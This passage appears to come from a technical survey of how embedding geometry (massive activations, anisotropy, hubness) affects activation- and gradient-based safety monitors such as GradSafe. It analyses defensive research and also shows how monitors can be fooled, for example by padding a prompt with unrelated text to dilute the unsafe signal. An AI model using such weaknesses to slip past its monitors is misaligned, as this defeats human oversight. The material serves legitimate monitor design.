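Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward block in the second of 32 layers greatly amplifies any input that lines up with one particular direction. Only a few tokens have such inputs, and their vectors jump in a handful of coordinates together, in nearly fixed proportions. These values persist through the middle layers until a block in the second-to-last layer cancels them with opposite values. The researchers could suppress massive activations by changing how the model normalises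 its vectors, without making it worse at language modelling.

Massive activations can make a monitor that averages over all tokens sensitive to prompt length. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate, and every other coordinate of the average has a typical size of 0.1. In a 100-token prompt, the large value contributes 20 to the average, and two unrelated prompts of this length have a cosine of about 0.91. In a 1,000-token prompt, it contributes only 2, and two such prompts have a cosine of about 0.09. A 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reference have a cosine of about 0.28. If the monitor uses a fixed threshold, an attacker could lower the score by adding text, regardless of its content. Leaving the first token out of the average would avoid this problem.

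The problem is milder in some newer models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after centring, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is an exception. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared embeddings from six large models and found that gpt-oss-120B's were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next model.

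### Adding a constant to every activation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how a common shift affects cosine similarity. They used an image model with one neuron for each of a set of bird features, such as a wing colour. Each neuron's vector lists its activation on every image, and each feature's vector lists which images show that feature. A good similarity measure should match each neuron to its own feature. The researchers then added 1 to every activation, which leaves the differences in activation between images unchanged.

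Cosine similarity went from one of the best measures to almost useless, while the other 17 measures did not change. The paper's text and table differ on how far cosine's AUPRC fell. The text gives a fall from 99.07% to 0.93%, while the table gives a fall from 0.8985 to 0.0443. The table's figures are probably right, because they match the difference it lists, −0.8542.

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on the 1% of images that contain its feature and 0 on the rest. Its cosine similarity is then 1 with the correct feature and 0.1 with a feature present in every image. Adding 1 to every activation lowers its similarity with the correct feature to 0.20 and raises its similarity with the universal feature to 0.995.

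Oikarinen and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's own average from its entries before taking the cosine. That works here because the shift is the same in every entry. The common mean of a language model's activations differs across coordinates, so subtracting one number from the whole vector leaves most of that mean in place. The monitor's designer has to subtract a mean vector computed over many inputs instead.

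### When rank-based measures beat cosine

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, confirmed that Pearson correlation does not fix the distortion. Across 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, Pearson correlation ordered sentence pairs almost exactly as cosine did. The study compared 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs and scored each measure by its rank correlation with the dataset's labels, such as human similarity ratings.

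In the ten models that spread their variance over many coordinates, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. In the other nine, where a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative raised the correlation by 0.055 on average, from a cosine baseline of 0.324. The best alternatives were rank correlation and measures that sum absolute differences. GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

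Across all 19 models, the share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain with a rank correlation of 0.86. To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the top ten from each model. In the nine crowded models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the ten well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because their leading directions carried useful information. These tests measured similarity of meaning, but a monitor has to measure similarity with respect to safety, which may lie in other directions.

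### What each repair removes

Centring subtracts the mean vector $\mu$ of a sample of activations from every vector. A small sample is enough, because with $n$ independent examples the error in the estimated mean leaves a baseline cosine of about $1/n$, or 0.01 for 100 examples. The sample has to resemble the inputs that the monitor will see, since a mean computed from short English questions leaves a shared component in long pieces of code. The sample should not consist of the unsafe references alone, because subtracting their mean would also remove the signal they share.

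Centring does not correct for coordinates that vary too much. Timkey and van Schijndel tested repairs by comparing the models' word similarities with human ratings. Centring helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still controlled the differences between pairs. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. In OPT, the variance around the mean is spread over thousands of directions, so centred cosines could work well. But in Qwen, two directions account for 98% of the variance at the layer measured, so centred vectors would still behave as if they had only about two dimensions.

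Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardising requires a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, and it was the most successful correction that Timkey and van Schijndel tried. It stops any single coordinate from dominating but cannot correct a dominant direction that is spread across many coordinates. If such a direction has equal weight in all 4,096 coordinates, they all have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it doesn't change the cosine similarity. Standardising can also amplify coordinates that contain mostly noise.

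*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes a trade-off in which standardising removes the upward bias but leaves cosines bunched near zero. That bunching can help a monitor, as the earlier comparison of 4,096 and 25 dimensions showed.

Whitening rescales directions instead of coordinates:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Every direction then has the same variance, and no two are correlated. The length of the whitened vector is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which the cosine ignores. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used a whitened cosine to compare a direction for refusing requests with one for correct reasoning, so that anisotropy would not produce a spurious correlation. From the middle layers on, the cosine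 was consistently negative, with an average size of about 0.13.

Whitening needs far more data than the other repairs. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 examples or fewer, the matrix has no inverse, so the designer has to add a small constant to its diagonal. Whitening also amplifies most the directions with the least measured variance, whose estimates are the least accurate when the sample is small.

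Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It needs no sample. Even a huge coordinate can only have the top rank, and a coordinate that always ranks top adds about $3/d$ to the score, or 0.0007 in 4,096 dimensions. Rank correlation doesn't remove the effect of a common mean spread over many ordinary coordinates, because that mean gives all vectors a similar order of ranks. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, rank correlation improved results at every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

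### When a repair removes the safety signal

These repairs treat large shared or variable components as a nuisance, so most of them weaken or remove the difference between safe and unsafe inputs if it lies in one of those components. Suppose that safe inputs have independent coordinates with a mean of zero, and that the standard deviation is 10 in one coordinate and 0.1 in the other 4,095. Unsafe inputs differ only by a shift of 20 in the large coordinate. A monitor compares each new input with one typical unsafe reference, and the repairs use statistics from safe inputs.

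| Repair | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (plain cosine) | 0.92 |
| Centring | 0.92 |
| Standardising | 0.52 |
| Whitening | 0.52 |
| Removing the dominant direction | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0.51 |

Standardising reduces the shift from 20 to 2 and gives every other coordinate as much influence as the one that carries the signal. After standardising, averaging 100 unsafe references would raise the AUROC to 0.66, still far below that of plain cosine. Standardising would help if the signal lay in the small coordinates instead, because the large coordinate would no longer dominate the similarity.

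Evidence on where safety signals lie in real models is mixed. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) shows that harmful and safe prompts separate fairly clearly along the top two principal components of chat models' last-layer activations, so removing those components would remove much of the visible separation. But the components were computed from both kinds of prompt together, which helps make the difference between them a dominant direction. In ordinary traffic, where unsafe prompts are rare, the same difference would contribute much less variance.

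*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems activate many of the same dominant directions. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics problems. The dominant directions would therefore be poor indicators of harm here, and suppressing them might improve detection.

Information can also lie entirely outside the dominant directions. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of a text from layers where two directions held 98% of the variance. The classifiers did no better than chance using only those two directions, but were 96% to 99% accurate using the rest. If a safety signal also lay outside the dominant directions, keeping only the top principal components to save storage would discard it.

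Some detectors rely on the shared direction itself. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Its score includes the angle to the shared direction, on the assumption that familiar queries stay close to that direction and unfamiliar ones move away from it. Removing the shared direction before scoring would remove what this part of the score measures.

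## Hubs and antihubs among the reference examples

High-dimensional data often contain hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points, and antihubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of none. A monitor that labels an input by its nearest references would rely heavily on the hubs and barely use the antihubs. The earlier calculation of the best match among many references does not hold if some references are hubs.

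### Counting neighbours

For a set $D$ of $n$ points, the k-occurrence count of a point $x$ is

$$N_k(x) = \#\{\,y \in D,\ y \neq x : x \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } y\,\}.$$

Every point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ is always $k$. If a few points have very high counts, many others must have low ones. The usual measure of this imbalance is the skewness of the counts,

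$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\big[(N_k - k)^3\big]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It is zero when the counts are symmetric around $k$ and large when there are strong hubs.

Some antihubs occur by chance alone. If all points were equally likely to be neighbours, a fraction of about $e^{-k}$ of them would have a count of zero, which is 37% for $k = 1$ and 0.7% for $k = 5$. The share of antihubs in a reference set therefore means little without the value of $k$.

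### Why central points become hubs

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and counted $N_5$ using Euclidean distance. The skewness of $N_5$ was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In three dimensions, a point's count was almost unrelated to its position. In 100 dimensions, the points nearest the mean had by far the highest counts, and the rank correlation between count and distance from the mean was −0.87.

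If each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance from a point $x$ to a random point $y$ is

$$E\,\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + d.$$

In any number of dimensions, a point near the mean is closer to the other points on average. This hardly matters in low dimensions, where most points have close neighbours. In high dimensions, all neighbours are far away and at nearly the same distance, so a slightly smaller average distance can make a central point the nearest neighbour of many others.

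The advantage of being close to the mean also grows with dimension. Radovanović and colleagues compared a point at a typical distance from the mean with one a fixed number of standard deviations closer. They proved that, beyond some dimension, the gap between the two points' average distances to other points keeps widening as dimensions are added. For a point two standard deviations closer, the gap is 0.59 in three dimensions and 0.96 in 100, while the distances themselves have a standard deviation of about 0.85 in both cases.

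Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, gives an approximation for the expected count in very high dimensions. For normally distributed coordinates it becomes

$$N_k(x) \approx n\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{6}\,\Phi^{-1}(k/n) - \sqrt{2}\,z}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the point's squared distance from the mean exceeds the average. With 10,000 points and $k = 10$, the expected counts are:

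| Squared distance from the mean | Expected $N_{10}$ |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below average | 481 |
| 2 below | 89 |
| 1 below | 10 |
| Average | 0.8 |
| 1 above | 0.03 |

The average count is 10, but a point at the average distance can expect less than one appearance.

Scaling every vector to unit length puts all points at the same distance from the origin, which removes the advantage if the origin is also the mean. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, simulated this with normally distributed data. At the highest dimension they tested, scaling reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. Cosine similarity does the same scaling, so it produces no hubs in such data.

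The average cosine between a unit-length reference $\hat r$ and all inputs is $\hat r \cdot \bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average of the unit-length inputs. When uncentred activations share a common direction, $\bar q$ is large, and the references most closely aligned with it score high on average across all inputs. Centring makes $\bar q$ small, but clusters can still have hubs of their own. In most of the 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, being a hub was more strongly associated with closeness to the centre of the point's own cluster than with closeness to the overall mean. Skewness also correlated more strongly with intrinsic dimension (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62).

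### Hubness in images and language models

Trained embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent its inputs, have many hubs and antihubs. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubness in four common image encoders on four collections of pictures. With $k = 5$, between 10% and 31% of the pictures were antihubs, and the top 1% appeared in nearest-neighbor lists 4.4 to 16.6 times as often as the average picture. Without hubness, fewer than 1% would be antihubs, and the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average.

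In language models, some hubs are useful. To predict the next token, a model compares its current activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues found that the hubs in this comparison were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one collection of mixed text, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not.

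Comparing activations with each other produced a different kind of hub. Nielsen and colleagues took the last-layer, last-token activations of 50,000 short passages and counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The hubs were mostly neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. These are the results for the same collection of mixed text:

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Hubs, unit length | Highest count, Euclidean | Highest count, unit length |
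|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 156 | 887 | 455 |
| Mistral | 292 | 201 | 2,723 | 596 |
| OPT | 181 | 180 | 700 | 707 |
| Llama | 85 | 34 | 279 | 164 |
| OLMo | 41 | 41 | 220 | 220 |

Scaling vectors to unit length helped a great deal in Pythia and Llama but not at all in OPT and OLMo, so switching to cosine similarity is not a reliable fix. The number of coordinates doesn't determine the number of hubs either. After 512 training steps, Pythia had no hubs on this text, but a later version with the same number of coordinates had 484.

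Skewness also varies with the kind of text. Nielsen and Hansen tested four pretrained sentence encoders and found skewness between 6.6 and 11.5 on newsgroup posts, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions and answers.

### A safe hub and an unsafe input

No one appears to have published a measurement of hubness in a safety monitor's reference set, so predictions about such monitors rest on these other systems and on the geometry.

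Monitors are most at risk when they mix safe and unsafe references and give each input the majority label of its $k$ nearest references. In their paper on *scikit-hubness*, software for measuring and reducing hubness, Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019) note that hubs can spread their labels too widely while information from antihubs is lost. GradSafe averages its unsafe references into one vector, so it has no set in which hubs could form. The monitor by Chen and colleagues finds the nearest of several stored centres, and one of those centres could be a hub.

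Suppose a mixed monitor uses Euclidean distance in 4,096 dimensions and every coordinate has a variance of 1. A typical vector then has a squared length of 4,096, and about one safe reference in 740 has a squared length at least three standard deviations lower. A safe reference exactly three standard deviations lower is a hub, because its squared distance to any input is on average 272 less than a typical reference's. An unsafe reference that shares a 5% signal with an unsafe input, as in the earlier example, has a squared distance to that input 410 less than a typical reference's. It is closer to that input than the safe hub about 78% of the time.

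If surrounding text dilutes the signal in the input to 1%, the unsafe reference's advantage drops to 183 and it beats the hub only 31% of the time. The input's closest match is then usually an unrelated safe example. With cosine similarity on centred vectors, the hub loses its advantage, and the unsafe reference beats it 99% of the time with the full signal and 84% with the diluted one.

A single safe hub can do this to many kinds of unsafe input. Radovanović and colleagues call a point a "bad hub" if its label differs from the labels of most points that have it as a neighbour. Attackers can also create hubs in retrieval systems by adding an entry that closely matches many unrelated queries.

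### Five hundred unsafe references

Suppose the mixed set has 500 safe and 500 unsafe references, the monitor uses $k = 5$, and 10% of the unsafe references (50) are antihubs. Chance alone would produce three or four. How much the excess matters depends on where the antihubs are.

If the unsafe references cover ten categories of harm with 50 examples each, and the 50 antihubs are spread evenly, every category still has 45 usable examples and the monitor loses little. If all the antihubs belong to one category, the monitor has no usable example of that category, even though its documentation would list as many examples for it as for any other. Smaller categories are more likely to lose all their examples by chance. With 250 categories of two examples each, and antihubs scattered at random, two or three categories would lose both examples on average.

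Antihubs tend to lie far from the centre of the data or of their cluster, so they are unlikely to be scattered at random. A category with unusual wording or formatting could have far more than its share, and the designer may also have the fewest examples from such categories.

However, an antihub may still be useful. $N_k$ describes how the references relate to each other, and a new input that closely paraphrases an antihub would probably still have it as a nearest neighbour. Even if an antihub appears in none of the other 999 references' neighbour lists, its true rate of appearance could be up to about 0.3%. To find unguarded categories, a designer would need to take new unsafe inputs from each category and check whether any of that category's references are among their nearest neighbours.

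Duplicates can also make the count misleading. The newsgroup data that Nielsen and Hansen used contained 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces. Of these, 252 had a count of zero and ten had counts above 100. They used $k = 10$, so probably the empty texts had identical vectors and the software kept picking the same ten. An antihub that duplicates a hub leaves no gap in coverage, but a large group of duplicates can fill all $k$ nearest-neighbor places and keep other references out.

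A monitor that stores only unsafe references and flags any input within a fixed distance of one of them is less vulnerable to hubness. It has no safe hubs that could displace an unsafe reference, and it still raises the alarm if one unsafe reference is closer than another. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when all points within a fixed distance count as neighbours. Using a fixed distance removes the competition for $k$ places, but central points still have an advantage.

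Two points can be counted as a match if their distance is among the smallest 0.1% of all pairwise distances. Among 10,000 normally distributed points in very high dimensions, the expected number of matches is then about 79 for a point whose squared distance from the mean is two standard deviations below average, about two for a point at the average, and 0.01 for a point two standard deviations above. Unsafe references near the mean would therefore cause most of the false alarms. If the designer tightens the threshold to stop these false alarms, inputs that resemble the references far from the mean become harder to catch.

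### Why counts make poor outlier scores

Some outlier detectors use $N_k$ as the score. A monitor that did this with safe references would count how many of them have the new input among their $k$ nearest neighbours, and flag the input if the count is low. Unlike a single distance threshold, this method can adapt to clusters of different density.

In high dimensions, though, a large share of ordinary points have a count of zero, just as outliers do. In the example with 10,000 points and $k = 10$, the approximation implies that nearly half of all points have a count of zero. The count can't distinguish an unsafe input at zero from the thousands of safe ones there, so a monitor that flagged only inputs with a count of zero would have a false-alarm rate of nearly 50%, and its threshold could not be set any lower.

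Angiulli avoids the ties by turning the question round. Instead of fixing the size of the neighbourhoods and counting, the CFOF score fixes the count and measures how large the neighbourhoods must become to reach it:

$$\text{CFOF}(x) = \min\left\{\frac{k'}{n} : N_{k'}(x) \geq \varrho n\right\}.$$

With $\varrho = 0.01$, a score of 0.3 means each point's neighbourhood must grow to 30% of the data before 1% of the points include $x$. Angiulli proved that these scores do not bunch together as the dimension grows, provided the data can contain outliers. But he also proved that, for data with independent coordinates in very high dimensions, the points farthest from the mean get the highest scores, so an unsafe input at an ordinary distance from the mean would get an ordinary score.

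### Correcting for hubs

Salvy and colleagues point out that deleting the hubs helps only briefly, because the next most central points take their place. Adding more data from the same distribution does not help. Most corrections instead adjust each distance according to how close the two points are to everything else.

Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, introduced, is the share of points that are farther from both $x$ and $y$ than $x$ and $y$ are from each other:

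$$\text{MP}(x, y) = \frac{\#\{\,j : d_{x,j} > d_{x,y} \ \text{and}\ d_{y,j} > d_{y,x}\,\}}{n}.$$

A simpler version multiplies the two shares. Suppose a safe hub is closer to an input than 99% of the data are, but the input is closer to the hub than just 50% of the data are, because many other points are also close to the hub. Their mutual proximity is 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495. An unsafe reference with shares of 98% and 97% scores 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95, so it is the better match even though it is slightly farther from the input.

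Local scaling uses only the nearest neighbours. One version, NICDM (the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure), divides each distance by the typical distances around both points:

$$\text{NICDM}(x, y) = \frac{d_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\mu_x \mu_y}},$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling) does something similar for cosines:

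$$\text{CSLS}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y),$$

where $r$ is a vector's average cosine with its nearest neighbours. If a safe hub has a cosine of 0.10 with the input and $r = 0.14$, its score is 0.06 before subtracting the input's own $r(x)$. An unsafe reference with a cosine of 0.09 and $r = 0.08$ scores 0.10 and wins. The term $r(x)$ is the same for every reference, so it cannot change which one is the best match. To correct the ranking, a monitor needs only one stored number per reference.

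Salvy and colleagues compared these corrections on image and music embeddings. ICDM repeats the NICDM step until all points have nearly the same average distance to their neighbours.

| Correction | Top 1%, relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Unit length | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (normal approximation) | 4.5 | 8% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| ICDM | 1.7 | 0% |

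Schnitzer and colleagues got a different ranking on 30 older data sets, where mutual proximity reduced the average skewness from 2.5 to 0.29 and NICDM reduced it only to 0.94. They estimated mutual proximity from the actual distances instead of from a normal approximation, and skewness is more sensitive to a few extreme hubs. No correction is clearly best for a new kind of data.

Reducing hubs helps a monitor only if it improves the monitor's decisions. Schnitzer and colleagues classified points by their nearest neighbours before and after correction. They found 34 statistically significant gains in accuracy in the 13 data sets with skewness above 1.4, three in the other 17, and no significant losses. The largest gain was on tweets about musicians, where NICDM raised accuracy with five neighbours from 26.6% to 53.0%.

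Nielsen and Hansen combined mutual proximity with a step that gives every coordinate the same normal distribution and then scales the vectors to unit length. With their four pretrained encoders, errors fell by 7% to 9% on the newsgroup posts but hardly changed on the two collections with low skewness. The extra step also reduces the influence of oversized coordinates, so lower hubness may not explain the whole gain. Mutual proximity alone left the empty texts as large hubs, but the combination reduced their counts to between 4 and 17.

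### When a correction hides an outlier

These corrections suit a monitor that finds the best match, but they can harm one that measures distance from safe examples. Suppose an unsafe input is twice as far from all its nearest safe references as a normal input would be. NICDM divides by the square root of the input's average distance to those references, which has also doubled, so the corrected distance is only 1.41 times the normal value.

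Salvy and colleagues met a stronger form of this problem when they extended ICDM to new points to judge whether generated images resemble real ones. Their formula rescales each new point until its average distance to its real neighbours matches that of the real images, so a poor image would look as close to them as a good one. They therefore added a filter that compares a new point's scaling factor with those of its neighbours and rejects the point if the mismatch is larger than for 95% of real images. The filter uses two neighbourhood sizes because some bad points can pass at one size by coincidence.

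A safety monitor could treat rejection by such a filter as an alarm. But at the same 95% setting, each of the two tests would reject about 5% of safe inputs, so the false-alarm rate would be between 5% and 10%. A higher setting would reduce false alarms but let through more outlying inputs whose distances the correction had made look normal.

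## Gradient monitors based on cosine similarity

Most later work on gradient monitors builds on GradSafe. It measures cosine similarity on about 8% of the rows and columns in a model's weight matrices. It selects these using four example prompts, with a rule that favours places where safe and unsafe gradients have opposite signs.

### How GradSafe scores a prompt

Xie and colleagues built GradSafe on Llama-2-7b-chat, with "Sure" as the target reply for every prompt. One of the two unsafe reference prompts asks for fake news about China. The other is a jailbreak that demands an "unhinged" second reply and then a pornographic story. The safe prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

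GradSafe then cuts each weight matrix's gradient into row and column slices. A row slice contains the gradients for the weights that feed one output coordinate, and a column slice contains the gradients for the weights applied to one input coordinate. Llama-2 7B has 1,359,872 row slices and 1,138,688 column slices, 2,498,560 in total. These counts match the seven large weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so each weight in those matrices belongs to one row slice and one column slice.

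For each slice, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unsafe gradients, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the safe ones, and $r = (u_1 + u_2)/2$ the reference. The similarity gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\cos(u_1, r) + \cos(u_2, r)}{2} - \frac{\cos(s_1, r) + \cos(s_2, r)}{2}.$$

GradSafe keeps the slices with a gap above 1 (about 160,000 rows and 40,000 columns), which the paper calls safety-critical parameters. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine with the reference on each slice, averages the results and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

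The main tests used XSTest and ToxicChat. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and about 7% of its test set is unsafe. The strongest baseline by AUPRC was Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned as a safety classifier on about 10,000 examples.

| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
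| GradSafe | **0.755** | **0.936** |
| Random guessing | 0.07 | 0.44 |

At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 67% of those in ToxicChat. GPT-4, when asked whether each prompt was safe, did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest and worse on ToxicChat. Llama-2, GPT-4 and the original Llama Guard date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how GradSafe would compare with current classifiers.

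### Selecting slices by sign

The unsafe gradients help to form the reference they are compared with, which inflates their similarity to it. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have equal length and a cosine of $c$ with each other, then

$$\cos(u_1, r) = \cos(u_2, r) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}.$$

If two unsafe gradients are perpendicular ($c = 0$) and equal in length, each has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with their mean. If their lengths differ, the average of the two cosines is between 0.5 and 0.707. Comparing the gradients with each other instead of with their mean would give 0.

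No cosine exceeds 1, so a gap above 1 is possible only if the safe gradients have a negative average cosine with the reference. If the unsafe gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the safe average has to be below −0.293. Even if they are identical, it has to be below 0. GradSafe therefore keeps slices where the gradients for the cake and pet prompts point, on average, against the reference. (GradCoo does the opposite and discards signs.)

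In the experiment, 56% of rows passed a gap threshold of 0.5 and 12% passed 1.0. If gradients on a slice were unrelated high-dimensional vectors, the safe cosines would be near 0 and the gap would be about 0.7, so nearly every slice would pass 0.5 and none would pass 1.0. Many slices must therefore have strongly positive or negative cosines, which follows from the way a model computes its gradients.

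### Why the slices are not independent

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $x$ into an output $y = Wx$ at one token position. Let $\delta$ be the error signal, which lists how much the loss would change if each coordinate of $y$ increased slightly. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$, so the whole gradient is an outer product:

$$G = \delta x^\top.$$

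Row $i$ of this matrix is just $x$ multiplied by the number $\delta_i$. If another prompt has activation $x'$ and error signal $\delta'$, the cosine between the matching rows is

$$\cos(G_i, G'_i) = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i \delta'_i)\,\cos(x, x').$$

The cosine for every row in the matrix has the same absolute value as the cosine between the activations, and the error signals affect only its sign. For columns, the absolute value comes from the cosine between the error signals, and the activations affect only the sign.

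With a single position, the 2,498,560 slices would have at most 448 different absolute cosines, one for the rows and one for the columns of each of the 224 matrices. The true number would be smaller still, because the query, key and value matrices in an attention layer all receive the same input. If a share $p$ of the kept rows in a matrix have matching signs, their average cosine is

$$(2p - 1)\,\cos(x, x').$$

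For example, if the activation cosine is 0.5, GradSafe's threshold of 0.25 corresponds to matching signs in 75% of the rows. The row part of the score is then a count of matching signs, scaled by one activation similarity per matrix.

Averaging 200,000 independent cosines would reduce the noise in the score by a factor of about 450. But if a change of wording lowers the activation cosine, it shrinks the cosines of all the rows in that matrix together, and averaging them does not remove this shared change.

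The outer product can also explain the published shares of rows. Suppose that the activations of all four reference prompts have the same pairwise cosine, between 0.35 and 0.54, and that each error coordinate is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative. A row has a gap above 1 only if the two unsafe signs agree and both safe signs are the opposite, which has a probability of one in eight.

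| Gap above | Rows, published | Columns, published | Unrelated vectors | One position, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.47% | 72.57% | 100% | 37.5% to 87.5% |
| 1.0 | 11.78% | 3.53% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.24% | 0.19% | 0% | 0% |

The published figures for rows are close to those for random signs, so random signs would pass about as many rows as GradSafe keeps. The number of rows that pass is therefore not evidence that they are related to safety. That evidence has to come from prompts not used in the selection. The figures for columns are closer to those for unrelated vectors, perhaps because error signals resemble each other less than activations do.

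### What happens over many token positions

A real prompt has many tokens, and the gradient adds up their outer products:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \delta_{t,i}\, x_t.$$

Each row now mixes the activations in its own proportions, so rows in the same matrix can have different absolute cosines. For example, two prompts might share the same pair of perpendicular, equally long activations. A row that combines them with weights of 1 and 0.1 for one prompt and −1 and 0.1 for the other has a cosine of −0.98, close to the sign rule's prediction. With weights of 1 and 1 for one prompt and −1 and 1 for the other, the cosine is 0.

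*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a study of what gradients contain, proves that a gradient matrix has a rank no higher than the number of tokens. For a 20-token prompt, all 4,096 rows of an attention matrix's gradient therefore lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions. *DAGER* (2024), a paper on reconstructing text from gradients, uses the same limit for the query, key and value matrices.

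When the loss covers one predicted token, only the last position contributes to the gradient of the feed-forward matrices in the final layer, so the sign rule holds exactly for those matrices. However, *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which applies GradSafe to dialogues, computes the loss over a separator marker as well as "Sure", so more than one position contributes even in the final layer.

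In earlier layers, how well the sign rule holds depends on how strongly one position dominates. Katz and colleagues examined one short prompt in GPT-2 medium. In a feed-forward matrix in the middle of the model, the slices with the largest gradients were almost identical to the last token's error signal, apart from their sign. The slices with the smallest gradients showed little of this pattern. GradSafe weights all these slices equally, so the sign rule probably describes only part of its score.

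### What the selected slices respond to

The selected slices carry information about new prompts. When Xie and colleagues skipped the selection and took one cosine over the entire gradient, AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's. But this test also changed how the slices were weighted, because the largest slices dominate a single cosine over the whole gradient, while GradSafe's average counts all slices equally. Averaging the cosines of all 2.5 million slices would have shown how much the selection itself adds.

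The choice of unsafe reference prompts affects AUPRC more than the choice of safe ones. With two unsafe prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five it was 0.928 ± 0.022, and with all ten it was 0.932. When the safe prompts changed, AUPRC stayed between about 0.93 and 0.94. This is somewhat reassuring, because the method needs only two safe prompts to decide which slices have opposite signs. But both pools contain simple requests that ChatGPT helped to write, so the test does not cover safe prompts about sensitive subjects.

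GradSafe also depends heavily on the model's safety training. With the version of Llama-2 without chat training, its AUPRC on XSTest was only 0.574, compared with 0.44 for random guessing. The error signal that enters the network from its output may explain this. Katz and colleagues show that this signal is a weighted sum of vocabulary vectors. The target token has a weight of $p - 1$, where $p$ is its probability, and every other token is weighted by its own probability.

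Suppose a chat model will almost certainly begin its answers to two unsafe prompts with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and its answer to a safe prompt with "Here". If the target is "Sure", both unsafe errors are roughly the vector for "I" minus the vector for "Sure", so their cosine is about 1. The safe error has the vector for "Here" in place of "I", and its cosine with each unsafe error is about 0.5 if the vocabulary vectors are perpendicular and equally long. A model that has never learned to refuse has no common opening for unsafe prompts, so their errors are less similar.

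The same reasoning may explain the results with other targets. "I'm sorry" gave an AUPRC of 0.914, but "I" alone gave only 0.687. If the model was already likely to begin with "I", the error vector was short and its direction depended on unlikely alternatives. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Gradient Cuff, another monitor, uses the length of the gradient instead.

All this suggests that GradSafe partly detects whether the model is about to refuse. If so, it should be weakest on the jailbreaks that work.

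### Independent tests of GradSafe

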